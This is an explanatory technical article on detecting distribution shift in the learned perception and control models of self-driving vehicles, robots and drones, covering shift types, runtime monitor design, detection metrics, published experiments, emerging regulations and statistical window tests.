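# Monitoring distribution shift in self-driving vehicles, robots and drones

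## What distribution shift is and what a monitor does

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Self-driving vehicles, robots and drones are exposed to it because they rely on learned models, mostly neural networks, to recognise objects, predict how people and vehicles will move and, in some designs, choose the machine's actions directly. Good results on data similar to a network's training examples are weak evidence of how it will behave on other data. Its output also gives no outward sign of an error, since an incorrect box around an object has the same format as a correct one. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in operation and raises an alarm when a check fails.

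### A drone trained by day and flown at night

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a future delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The drone's software has four stages. Perception uses sensor data to estimate where the drone is and what surrounds it, prediction forecasts how those objects will move, planning picks a path, and low-level controllers drive the propellers.

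Images that drones capture at night have much lower contrast, brightness and signal-to-noise ratio than daytime images. *Prompt-Driven Temporal Domain Adaptation for Nighttime UAV Tracking* (2024) treats this difference as the main obstacle to tracking objects after dark. Vehicle headlights also disturb the visual features that a network learned from daytime images, and according to *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), the detector may then misplace the vehicle's bounding box or miss the vehicle altogether.

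Iaboni and Abichandani (2026), in *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection*, measured the loss in accuracy. They flew a drone over a university campus, labelled the vehicles in 10,489 images, and trained the same detector design on different parts of the collection. They scored it by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles, makes fewer false detections and places its boxes more tightly. On night images, the detector scored 70.5 after training on day images alone, 80.0 after training on both, and 84.5 after training on night images alone. The amount of data does not explain the gap, because there were fewer night images than day images. The drone also carried a thermal camera, which keeps its contrast in the dark, so a drone with only a colour camera would probably lose more.

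An emergency landing system for drones over cities, described by Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), shows what the later stages do with such an error. A network labels every pixel of an image as road, building, tree, low vegetation and so on. Ordinary software then discards any spot too close to a road, car or building and ranks the rest by hazard. When the researchers gave this software correct labels, they found no mistakes in its choices, so a bad choice probably comes from the network. Suppose the network labels a stretch of road as low vegetation. The ranking gives low vegetation its lowest hazard value, so the planner sends the drone there, and the controllers fly the route accurately. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) shows the same type of network making mistakes on drone footage from outside its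 dataset, shot at sunset.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write *x* for an input, such as an image, and *y* for the correct answer, such as the objects in it. The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, p(y) how often each answer occurs, and p(y|x) how likely each answer is for a given input. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

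In a *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The usual example is the drone at night, when the images are darker than the training images but what counts as a truck has not changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other causes, including a camera that has begun to blur, heavier rain or fog than the designers allowed for, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

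In a *label shift*, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. Pedestrians look the same there, but an ambiguous image is more likely to show one. For example, a blurred upright shape might occur four times as often in image patches with a pedestrian as in patches without one. The shape is then a pedestrian about 4% of the time if 1% of patches contain a pedestrian, and about 31% of the time if 10% do. A detector tuned to the old country will dismiss shapes that now deserve attention. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include a class of object absent from training.

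In a *concept shift*, p(y|x) itself changes. For example, a drone's controller may use a learned model that predicts how the drone will move from its present state and the motor command. As the motors wear, the same command in the same state produces a different movement, and the predictions become dangerously inaccurate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learned model, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. If p(x) stays the same, a monitor that examines only inputs cannot detect the shift. The drone's monitor can also use the actual movement, which sensors measure a moment after each prediction, and compare it with the prediction. A monitor cannot check predictions from camera images this way, because the images do not come with correct answers.

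Real shifts are often mixtures. Nightfall darkens the images and also changes how many vehicles and pedestrians are about.

### Unusual inputs and ordinary mistakes

A shift is a property of a population of inputs, so one strange image does not establish it. For example, a few dark frames recorded in a tunnel are not enough to show a shift. Monitoring research calls a single input unlike those represented in the training data an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input. A shift can also occur when no single input is unusual. Every frame in an hour of light rain may resemble something in the training data, while the hour as a whole does not, because the training data mixed rain with sun and snow from many trips.

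Distribution shifts and OOD inputs are different from model errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and point out that this set only partly overlaps with the set of familiar inputs. When they brightened an image classifier's test photographs by a factor of two, its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs would have thrown away four correct answers for every wrong one. Errors on familiar inputs are more dangerous, because a test of familiarity cannot catch them. To measure how many errors OOD detection misses, the team simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 test collections and two network designs. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes of objects the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7%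 of the network's errors in most trials, and it missed more when the images were only altered. These were small everyday photographs, so the percentages may not carry over to a vehicle's camera, but an OOD detector on a vehicle would also miss errors on familiar inputs.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. These conditions may differ from those the training data cover. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore assign separate monitors to departures from the ODD, unfamiliar inputs within it, and signs of error in the model itself.

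### The parts of a monitor

Dario and colleagues built a monitor for a network that locates the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The monitor is simple enough to show how its parts work together.

The *reference set* is the stored sample of trusted data that the monitor compares new data against. In the runway monitor, it is the network's training images. The monitor computes four numbers from each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. A curve fitted to each number over the reference set shows which values are common and which are rare. Many monitors reduce such a comparison to a single *score* for how unusual an input looks. Others apply a statistical *test* to a *window*, which is a group of recent inputs. The *threshold* is the limit beyond which the monitor treats data as too unusual. In the runway monitor,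 it cuts off the extreme values of each property, for instance the outermost 1%. If any of the four numbers falls outside its range, the monitor raises an *alarm* and the system discards the image before the network processes it.

A monitor can check a model's input, its output, or its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) attributes this distinction to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The network's own confidence is one output a monitor could use, but Sinha and colleagues warn that classification networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar data.

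An alarm improves safety only if something acts on it. The *fallback* is the action or simpler controller that takes over after an alarm. In the drone emergency landing system of Guerin and colleagues, if the monitor raises an alarm on the best landing site, the software tries the next best. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute where it is. A road vehicle that cannot continue its trip may enter a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a stop. Designing a safe fallback is a separate problem from detection.

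### Measuring detection

The runway experiment also supplies numbers for the basic measures. Dario and colleagues ran their monitor on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen, and counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, drew a false box or placed the box too loosely. They report shares of all images, which convert to these counts, give or take one or two for rounding:

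| | Network wrong | Network right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 91 | 332 | 423 |
| No alarm | 356 | 1,433 | 1,789 |
| Total | 447 | 1,765 | 2,212 |

*Recall* is the share of cases needing an alarm in which the monitor raises one, here 91 of 447, or 20%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable inputs on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 332 of 1,765, or 19%. The two rates are almost equal, so the monitor did little better on these images than random alarms would have. Another monitor in the same experiment, which compared values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections, reached the same 20% recall with a false alarm rate of 8%.

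Recall and false alarm rate both depend on whether the table's columns count network errors or unfamiliar images. When the team blurred the test images to a medium degree, the input monitor rejected every one, although the network was still right on 58% of them. The monitor made no mistakes if it is judged on detecting unfamiliar images, but if it is judged on detecting network errors, it had a recall of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

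Recall and the false alarm rate also rise and fall together as the threshold changes, so researchers often report a measure that covers all thresholds. The *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen input that should raise an alarm is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. It is 50% for a score no better than chance and 100% for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

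*FPR95* is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, but papers use the name for two different quantities. *In or Out?* (2023), which examines how researchers test OOD detectors, sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts, which are missed detections. Other papers set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs, so FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that trigger a false alarm. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another and switch between the two definitions without explanation. A reader comparing two published values has to check which definition each paper uses.

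A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a known detector on a network trained with small photographs of animals and vehicles. The detector's AUROC was 90% when the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of house numbers, but it missed 51% of them at the threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of familiar photographs. At the same threshold, it missed only 4% of a different collection of unfamiliar pictures. A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a moving machine, since at 30 images a second it comes to 90 false alarms a minute if every image counts separately.

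### The instant, the mission and the retraining cycle

These measures describe how a monitor performs alongside a single model. Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge the whole machine, whose learned models run in a feedback loop where each action changes what the sensors record next. A drone's model makes the same error when it misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar species as when it misses a nearby tree, but the first miss will probably do no harm and the second may end the flight. Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting problems at three timescales, each of which calls for a different kind of monitor.

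For each immediate decision, the machine has to determine whether it can rely on the current output. At high speed, missing an obstacle in a single image can make a collision unavoidable. A monitor that scores individual inputs or outputs suits this task if it is fast and has a fallback ready, because a robot must always do something, even after an alarm. Sinha and colleagues argue that the monitor should also use other sensors and the rest of the software, since the goal is to judge whether the next action is safe.

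Over a whole mission, the inputs are not independent of one another. A car usually drives through one kind of weather per trip, so its inputs differ from the shuffled training data even when nothing is wrong, and a statistical test that assumes independent samples can flag an ordinary wet afternoon as a fault. At this scale, it is useful to know how many detections in a row a drone can miss before it fails. Monitors that test windows of inputs, or add up scores over time, can separate a lasting fault from an isolated one, but they introduce a *detection delay*, the time from the start of the shift to the alarm. The machine may also cause the shift itself. If engineers collected their data with a slow, cautious drone and the drone then flies aggressively, other aircraft and people may react in ways that do not appear in the data. In that case, slowing down reduces both the shift and the danger.

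The retraining cycle runs over weeks or months and many missions. On this timescale, a monitor can work offline, comparing a fleet's logs with the training data to show where the two have diverged. Its scores can also help engineers choose which inputs to store, label and add to the next training set. Some of that selection has to happen on board, because a small delivery drone cannot keep everything it records. Sinha and colleagues observe that saving data only after a crash or near miss would not be enough, because a reliable drone seldom fails as a whole even when its learned components often make errors.

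## Deciding what the monitor must detect

A monitor can detect a departure from the stated conditions of use, an unfamiliar input, an error by the model or a decline in the machine's performance. To choose among these, engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the data that could give warning of it.

### From a hazard to a signal

Hodge and colleagues place this decision at the start of development, as part of the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers list the hazards of the whole system, find how each component could contribute to them, and set safety requirements for each component. They use the same analysis to determine what a monitor has to detect and how soon.

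Suppose the hazard is a car hitting a pedestrian it failed to detect. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. The pedestrian detector must find the person before the car is that close, and a monitor meant to catch the detector's misses must raise its alarm by then too. The monitor might watch the camera image, or check whether the camera and radar disagree. The reference set needs to include pedestrians at 21 metres and beyond, in all the light and weather conditions the ODD allows.

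When a drone has to make an emergency landing in a city, the hazard is landing on a road, and the component to monitor is the network that labels the ground. A labelling error matters only if it leads the drone to choose a road as its landing site, so the monitor can check the chosen site and ignore the rest of the image. The monitor's reference set should contain aerial images of cities taken from the heights at which the drone picks a site.

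Training data may need filtering before they can serve as a good reference set. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 (64%) of their 12,212 runway images were inside the ODD they had written. They removed the rest because a monitor trained on them would have treated approaches outside the ODD as normal. They also kept all images of each runway together when they split the data into training and validation sets. Images of one runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of training images in the validation set.

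Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the monitor's requirement as a number, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given recall, because developers cannot test for "a robust detector". They also warn against treating such a number as a level of safety, because a component that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. Written requirements may also fall short of what the designers intended, a problem known as the *semantic gap*. For example, an ODD might permit rain without mentioning reflections from wet roads. The designers meant the car to cope with wet roads, but the training data and the monitor may both fail to account for the reflections.

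### Where the ODD, the data and the model diverge

Hodge and colleagues draw the possible inputs as a set of regions. The whole space, W, contains everything the system could meet in the world. The ODD is a region C within W, and the model adequately covers only a part of C, which they call M. M leaves out the rest of C because the developers collected too little data there, or faulty data. M also has holes, labelled B, where the model cannot give the right answer because of its structure or training.

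Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market:

- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. Nobody designed the car to read it.
- A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. The car should be able to read it, but the model had too few examples to learn from.
- Another European sign lies in B. The developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and with those settings the model did not learn this sign. An overall score can hide such a failure if the sign makes up a small share of the data.

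These cases call for different checks. A satellite position and a map are enough to show that the car has left Europe. A comparison with the training images might catch the rare sign, but it would probably accept the sign in B because the training data contain images like it. To catch the sign in B, a monitor would need evidence from the network itself or from another source, such as a map of sign locations. To fix the problem, developers can collect more images of the rare sign, but for the sign in B they have to change the model or its training.

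The regions also depend on how wide a range of conditions the system is designed for. A fully autonomous car with no restrictions on where or when it drives has an ODD that covers the whole world. C then equals W, so the car cannot leave its ODD and is supposed to handle every unfamiliar sign.

Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" for all of these problems, while Dario and colleagues reserve it for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD. The narrower usage is more useful in practice because an alarm then indicates what went wrong. Under either usage, as Hodge and colleagues point out, an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe, but the safety case offers no assurance about it.

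### Testing the three targets on runway images

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each target and ran them in sequence around their runway detector, a small YOLOv5 network.

The ODD monitor applies fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply in flight. It accepts an image if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of the centreline, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and within set limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The OOD monitor is the check of brightness, saturation, entropy and edges described earlier, and both monitors run before the network.

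The model-error monitor runs afterwards. To prepare it, the researchers recorded values from the last layer before the network's output each time the network correctly detected a runway in the training images. They grouped these values and defined a box around each group using the minimum and maximum of each value. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when a detection's values fall outside every box.

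These are the results for each monitor and for two combinations on the same 2,212 test images as before, again converted from shares of all images:

| Monitors in use | Network errors caught | Correct results discarded | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model error | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model error | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
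| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch far more errors than any one of them does, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement one another. But three independent monitors with the same individual rates would catch about 51% of the errors, so the result shows only that the monitors are not redundant. The last column shows less benefit. With all three in use, the system discards 41% of the images, and the error rate among the rest falls by only 2.5 percentage points. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two does not lower that error rate. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors discard too many good results for use in a safety-critical system.

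The table is a harsh test of the ODD monitor because the monitor is meant to enforce limits, not predict errors. The network was right on 78% of the images this monitor rejected, but the aircraft was outside its permitted approach in those images.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images with extra brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur. The ODD monitor could not respond because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same. An ODD monitor covers only the conditions that a sensor measures. The written ODD excludes fog, but the monitor could not enforce that condition because the dataset contains no weather readings.

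The other two monitors failed in different ways. The OOD monitor rejected almost every image with light noise, much as it did with ordinary blur. But with a medium blur like that of frosted glass, it caught 16% of the errors and discarded 22% of the correct results, which is worse than random rejection. The blur must have left the four image properties within their usual ranges in most images. With heavy noise, the model-error monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because it examines the runways the network reports. If noise makes the network miss the runway entirely, the monitor may have nothing to examine. The same limitation would matter for a missed pedestrian, so a monitor of this design suits false detections better than missed ones.

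### Inputs, internal features, outputs and behaviour

A monitor that watches raw inputs can raise an alarm before the model has processed them, and it keeps working if the model is faulty. However, it cannot measure how well the model handles those inputs. Simple image statistics also carry little information about content. Hodge and colleagues describe a *feature gap*, in which two objects differ in meaning but share a texture or shape, so an algorithm that learned those features cannot tell them apart. An overturned lorry, for instance, may have much the same colours and edges as a roadside wall.

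Internal features are the values inside a network as it processes an input, and they reflect what the network has extracted from the image. In the runway test, monitors that used them had the best ratio of errors caught to correct results discarded. But the cause of an alarm is harder to establish. Dario and colleagues note that unusual internal values may come from an unfamiliar image or from the network misreading a familiar one, so they class all such monitors as detectors of model error, including many that their inventors called OOD detectors.

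Outputs are the easiest signal to obtain, and some checks on them need no statistics. A detected pedestrian four metres tall, or a car that vanishes for one frame and then returns, is probably a mistake. Engineers must write these checks for each application, and the checks miss errors that are plausible and consistent over time. A monitor can also use the disagreement among the outputs of several separately trained models.

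Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate algorithms wrapped around it. A built-in detector is efficient because only one algorithm runs, but its performance is tied to that of the component it checks. A separate detector checks the model independently but needs more computation. They recommend monitoring several signals, since a system may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. They also note that a detector sensitive enough to pick up a subtly new kind of object is more easily disrupted by noise and small changes of scene.

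The remaining option is to monitor the machine's behaviour, such as how closely a drone passes obstacles or how often a gripper drops what it lifts. Behaviour reflects the combined effect of every component, including faults that don't appear in the images, but it can be measured only after the machine has acted.

### Alarms only for shifts that harm the task

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), Farid, Veer and colleagues give a formal test of behaviour that counts a shift only if it raises the average *cost* of the task, a number from 0 to 1 that the robot measures at the end of each trial. For a robot arm, the cost is 0 if the arm lifts the object properly and 1 otherwise. For a drone, the cost is 0 if the drone stays beyond a set distance from every obstacle, and it rises as the drone passes closer.

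The method starts with training. Alongside the *policy*, the learned rule that turns sensor data into actions, it produces an upper bound on the policy's expected cost in conditions like those of training. The bound is the average cost over the training environments plus a margin from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a learned rule is likely to do on new cases. More training environments make the margin smaller. The robot then completes *n* trials in its new surroundings, and the monitor raises an alarm if

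average cost of the new trials > bound + √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n)

The square root term allows for the chance that a small sample is unrepresentative. If the bound is wrong with probability at most δ, the false alarm rate is at most δ + δ′.

The team trained a robot arm to pick up mugs and obtained a bound of 0.1 with δ = 0.01. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, δ′ can be 0.04. The formula then requires six failures in ten trials for an alarm, or 23 in a hundred. The test requires a higher failure rate when the sample is small, but it still detects a large decline quickly. When the researchers gave the real arm bowls instead of mugs, the detector raised an alarm after three attempts.

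The researchers tested the task-driven detectors on a drone whose policy uses a depth image to choose among recorded manoeuvres. In simulation, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that left the average cost almost the same. The task-driven detectors almost always ignored this change, raising alarms on 0.1% of the test sets, while two standard detectors based on the network's outputs raised alarms on 100% and 98.6%. The method can also catch shifts that don't appear in the camera images. When a fan blew on the real drone at up to about 5 metres per second, the wind was not visible in the depth images, but the drone flew closer to obstacles and the detectors raised an alarm at the fan's highest setting. Ten flights through a course with narrower gaps, which the researchers had designed to be harder, were not enough to trigger an alarm.

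The main drawback of task-driven detection is that the monitor can't respond until the machine performs badly. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs to avoid this. A graded cost, such as one based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, also helps because it can rise without a crash. A car might use near misses and hard braking in the same way. The average cost can stay level while rare, severe failures become more common, if ordinary trials go better. The guarantee also assumes that the new environments are independent samples from one distribution, which successive streets on a single drive are not. Task-driven detection therefore suits decisions about a mission or a fleet better than immediate decisions to brake.

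### What the rules require

The most important new texts for road vehicles are two parallel regulations that the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Neither was binding on manufacturers across the participating countries by December 2026.

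Under UN Regulation No. 185, a manufacturer's approval in one participating country will be recognised by the others. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of them object. By contrast, each country has to put the companion Global Technical Regulation into effect through its own regulatory process, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

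Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security company's summary, the standard requires safety at least equal to that of a competent human driver within the ODD but does not prescribe a particular technology. A manufacturer could use an OOD detector as part of its safety case, but could also rely on other evidence. The accompanying guidance document explains the requirements and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, creates no new obligations.

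The duty to monitor performance is separate from each vehicle's duty to reach a safe state. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers will have to monitor performance continuously and vehicles will have to record safety-relevant data. This monitoring can reveal a decline across a fleet but may not stop a particular car in time. AUTOCRYPT explains that under the UN rules, a car that needs a person to take over must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if that person does not respond.

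China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 July 2026, imposes a similar duty. If the person responsible for taking over fails to do so, the car must manoeuvre itself into a minimal risk condition. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. A car can easily detect a missing response but not an unfamiliar scene, and a duty to stop gives no protection if the car doesn't detect that it needs to stop.

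The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency asked on 31 July 2026 for comments on the guidance's topics and plans to release drafts chapter by chapter.

The main industry standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. A network facing a distribution shift is usually in this position. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address.

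Aviation is at an earlier stage. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued a concept paper with guidance on machine learning, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The industry's own standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is still an unpublished draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European committee helping to write it.

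Like the safety case, the draft starts with a hazard assessment of the whole system. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a narrow scope for the first edition. It will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, so a drone policy trained by trial and error would not be covered until the second edition. The first edition will also exclude the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, which apply to components whose failure could have the gravest consequences.

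## Comparing recent data with the training data

Once engineers have chosen a signal to monitor, they need a way to decide whether its recent values still resemble the reference set. A window test checks many inputs together, perhaps the last 16 or the last 1,000, but this delays detection.

### Three measures of distance

A camera image has too many pixels to compare directly, so most window tests first reduce each input to a smaller set of numbers, or *features*. A feature can be as simple as average brightness, or it can be a value from inside the network. For a single feature, the *empirical cumulative distribution function* (ECDF) of a sample gives the share of its values that are no greater than *x*:

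F(x) = (number of values ≤ x) / (number of values in the sample)

Suppose 150 of 500 reference images have a brightness of 80 or less, so F_ref(80) = 0.30. If 24 of the last 32 frames are that dark, F_new(80) = 0.75, and the two curves are 0.45 apart at that point.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance* is the largest gap between the curves at any value of *x*:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

D lies between 0 and 1 whatever the units of the feature. It depends on how many values have moved past some point, but not on how far. If every frame in a tunnel is darker than every reference image, D is 1, and it stays at 1 if the frames darken further. D also responds weakly to rare extremes. If a loose cable turns 5% of otherwise normal frames black, the gap is at most 0.05, apart from sampling noise. A change in spread around the same average is also hard to detect, because it splits the difference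 into one gap above the reference curve and another below it. The *Kuiper distance* adds the largest gap in each direction, so it responds better to such a change.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance, W, is the average distance the values in one sample would have to move to match the other. If camera frames from a tunnel are already darker than the training frames and darken by another 50 grey levels, W rises by 50. If a loose cable changes the brightness of 5% of frames from 100 to 0, W is about 5. W has the same units as the feature, so designers must rescale the features or set a separate threshold for each one. A few extreme sensor readings can also dominate W.

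Both distances can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half the reference images are bright with many edges, and half are dark with few. A faulty camera then sends dark images with many edges, because noise registers as edges, and bright images with few, because the detail is washed out. Brightness and number of edges could each keep the same distribution, so D and W would be near zero for both features.

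*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a *kernel*, a function k(a, b) that is close to 1 when two inputs are alike and close to 0 when they are far apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), with σ set to the median distance between the inputs. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = average k(ref, ref′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(ref, new)

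The averages exclude comparisons of an input with itself. When both samples come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar across the samples as within them, so the terms nearly cancel. The result depends on σ, because too large a value makes all inputs look alike and too small a value makes them all look different.

A *permutation test* checks whether an MMD value is unusually large. It pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses 100 splits per test, which multiplies the computation.

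### How many inputs a test needs

Two samples from the same distribution still differ by chance, and the difference tends to be larger when the samples are small. For *n* reference values and *m* new ones, all independent, the KS test raises an alarm if approximately

D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m) / nm)

Here α is the probability of a false alarm in one test. At 1%, the first square root is 1.63. With 500 reference values and a camera that supplies 10 frames a second, the thresholds are:

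| New frames | Time to collect them | Threshold for one feature | Threshold for 300 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 s | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 3.2 s | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 6.4 s | 0.22 | 0.31 |

If brightness is the only feature, the gap of 0.45 in the earlier example is large enough to raise an alarm at any of these window sizes. A gap of 0.25 would raise one with 64 frames but not with 32. A larger reference set barely lowers the threshold. With 50,000 values, the threshold for 32 new frames falls from 0.30 to 0.29. The reason to collect more reference data is to cover more of the conditions the machine will meet.

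The last column accounts for testing many features at once. If a monitor ran 300 independent tests at 1% each, at least one would give a false alarm in 95% of ordinary windows. The *Bonferroni correction* divides α by the number of features, so each test here uses a level of 0.0033%. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because it is valid however the features depend on one another. The correction slows detection, because the monitor now needs about 70 frames to bring the threshold back down to 0.30. It is also stricter than necessary when many features carry the same information.

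Rabanser and colleagues tested these methods on small images of digits and everyday objects, which they altered in many ways, including adding noise, rotating the images and removing one class. The best method overall applied KS tests with the Bonferroni correction to the probabilities that a classifier assigned to each class. At a 5% significance level, it detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 70% from 1,000. It detected 54% of large shifts from only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones. The best version of MMD detected 43% of all shifts from 100 images and 61% from 1,000, so comparing the features jointly brought no general advantage. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) also reports that larger windows generally improved detection on aerial images.

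A detected shift may be harmless. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the reference images and the new images showed objects from different ranges of angles. The test correctly detected this, but the classifier remained accurate. The test even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes slanted differently in the two sets.

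Another method is to train a classifier to tell the new data from the reference data. If the classifier does better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to road-test data, including cases where another vehicle cuts in. The classifier also scores each example, which helps engineers find the situations responsible for the difference. But Rabanser and colleagues found that the method performed badly with 100 images or fewer, so it is better suited to comparing driving logs than to testing on a moving car.

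A test can also be too slow to use. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) found that a KS test took 95 seconds per window with a simulated reference set of one million images. Their alternative took less than a thousandth of a second. It stores ten confidence levels and, for each one, a lower bound on the share of familiar inputs on which the network is at least that confident. It raises an alarm when the shares in a new window fall far enough below these bounds. With windows of 50 photographs and one widely used network, the method reached an AUROC of 95%, against 87% for the KS test. But because it relies on the network's confidence, it would probably miss a shift that leaves the network confidently wrong.

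These error rates apply to one window. A test with a 1% false alarm rate, run on a new window every 3.2 seconds, produces about 11 false alarms an hour when nothing has changed. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false alarm over T independent windows as 1 − (1 − α)^T, where α is the false alarm rate for one window.

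### Why successive frames carry less evidence

The KS threshold assumes that the new values are independent samples, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. Suppose all 32 frames in the window come from one shaded street and are as dark as the darkest third of the reference images. D is then at least 0.67, more than twice the threshold, even if the reference set contains hundreds of shaded streets.

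*The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for the CMB* (2011), a study of the cosmic microwave background, explains why the KS distance tends to be larger when values are positively correlated, even without a shift. Such values cluster together and cover less of the range than independent values would.

The *effective sample size* gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost. It is the number of independent values that would estimate an average equally well. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), written for fluid simulations, gives the formula

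n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ_k)

where ρ_k is the correlation between values *k* steps apart and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, which falls to 0.81 at two steps, 0.73 at three and so on, 32 frames are worth about 2.4 independent ones. The KS test compares whole distributions, not averages, so the figure is only a guide. Still, a higher frame rate would fill the window sooner without adding much evidence. Taking one frame every few seconds reduces the correlation but makes the test slower.

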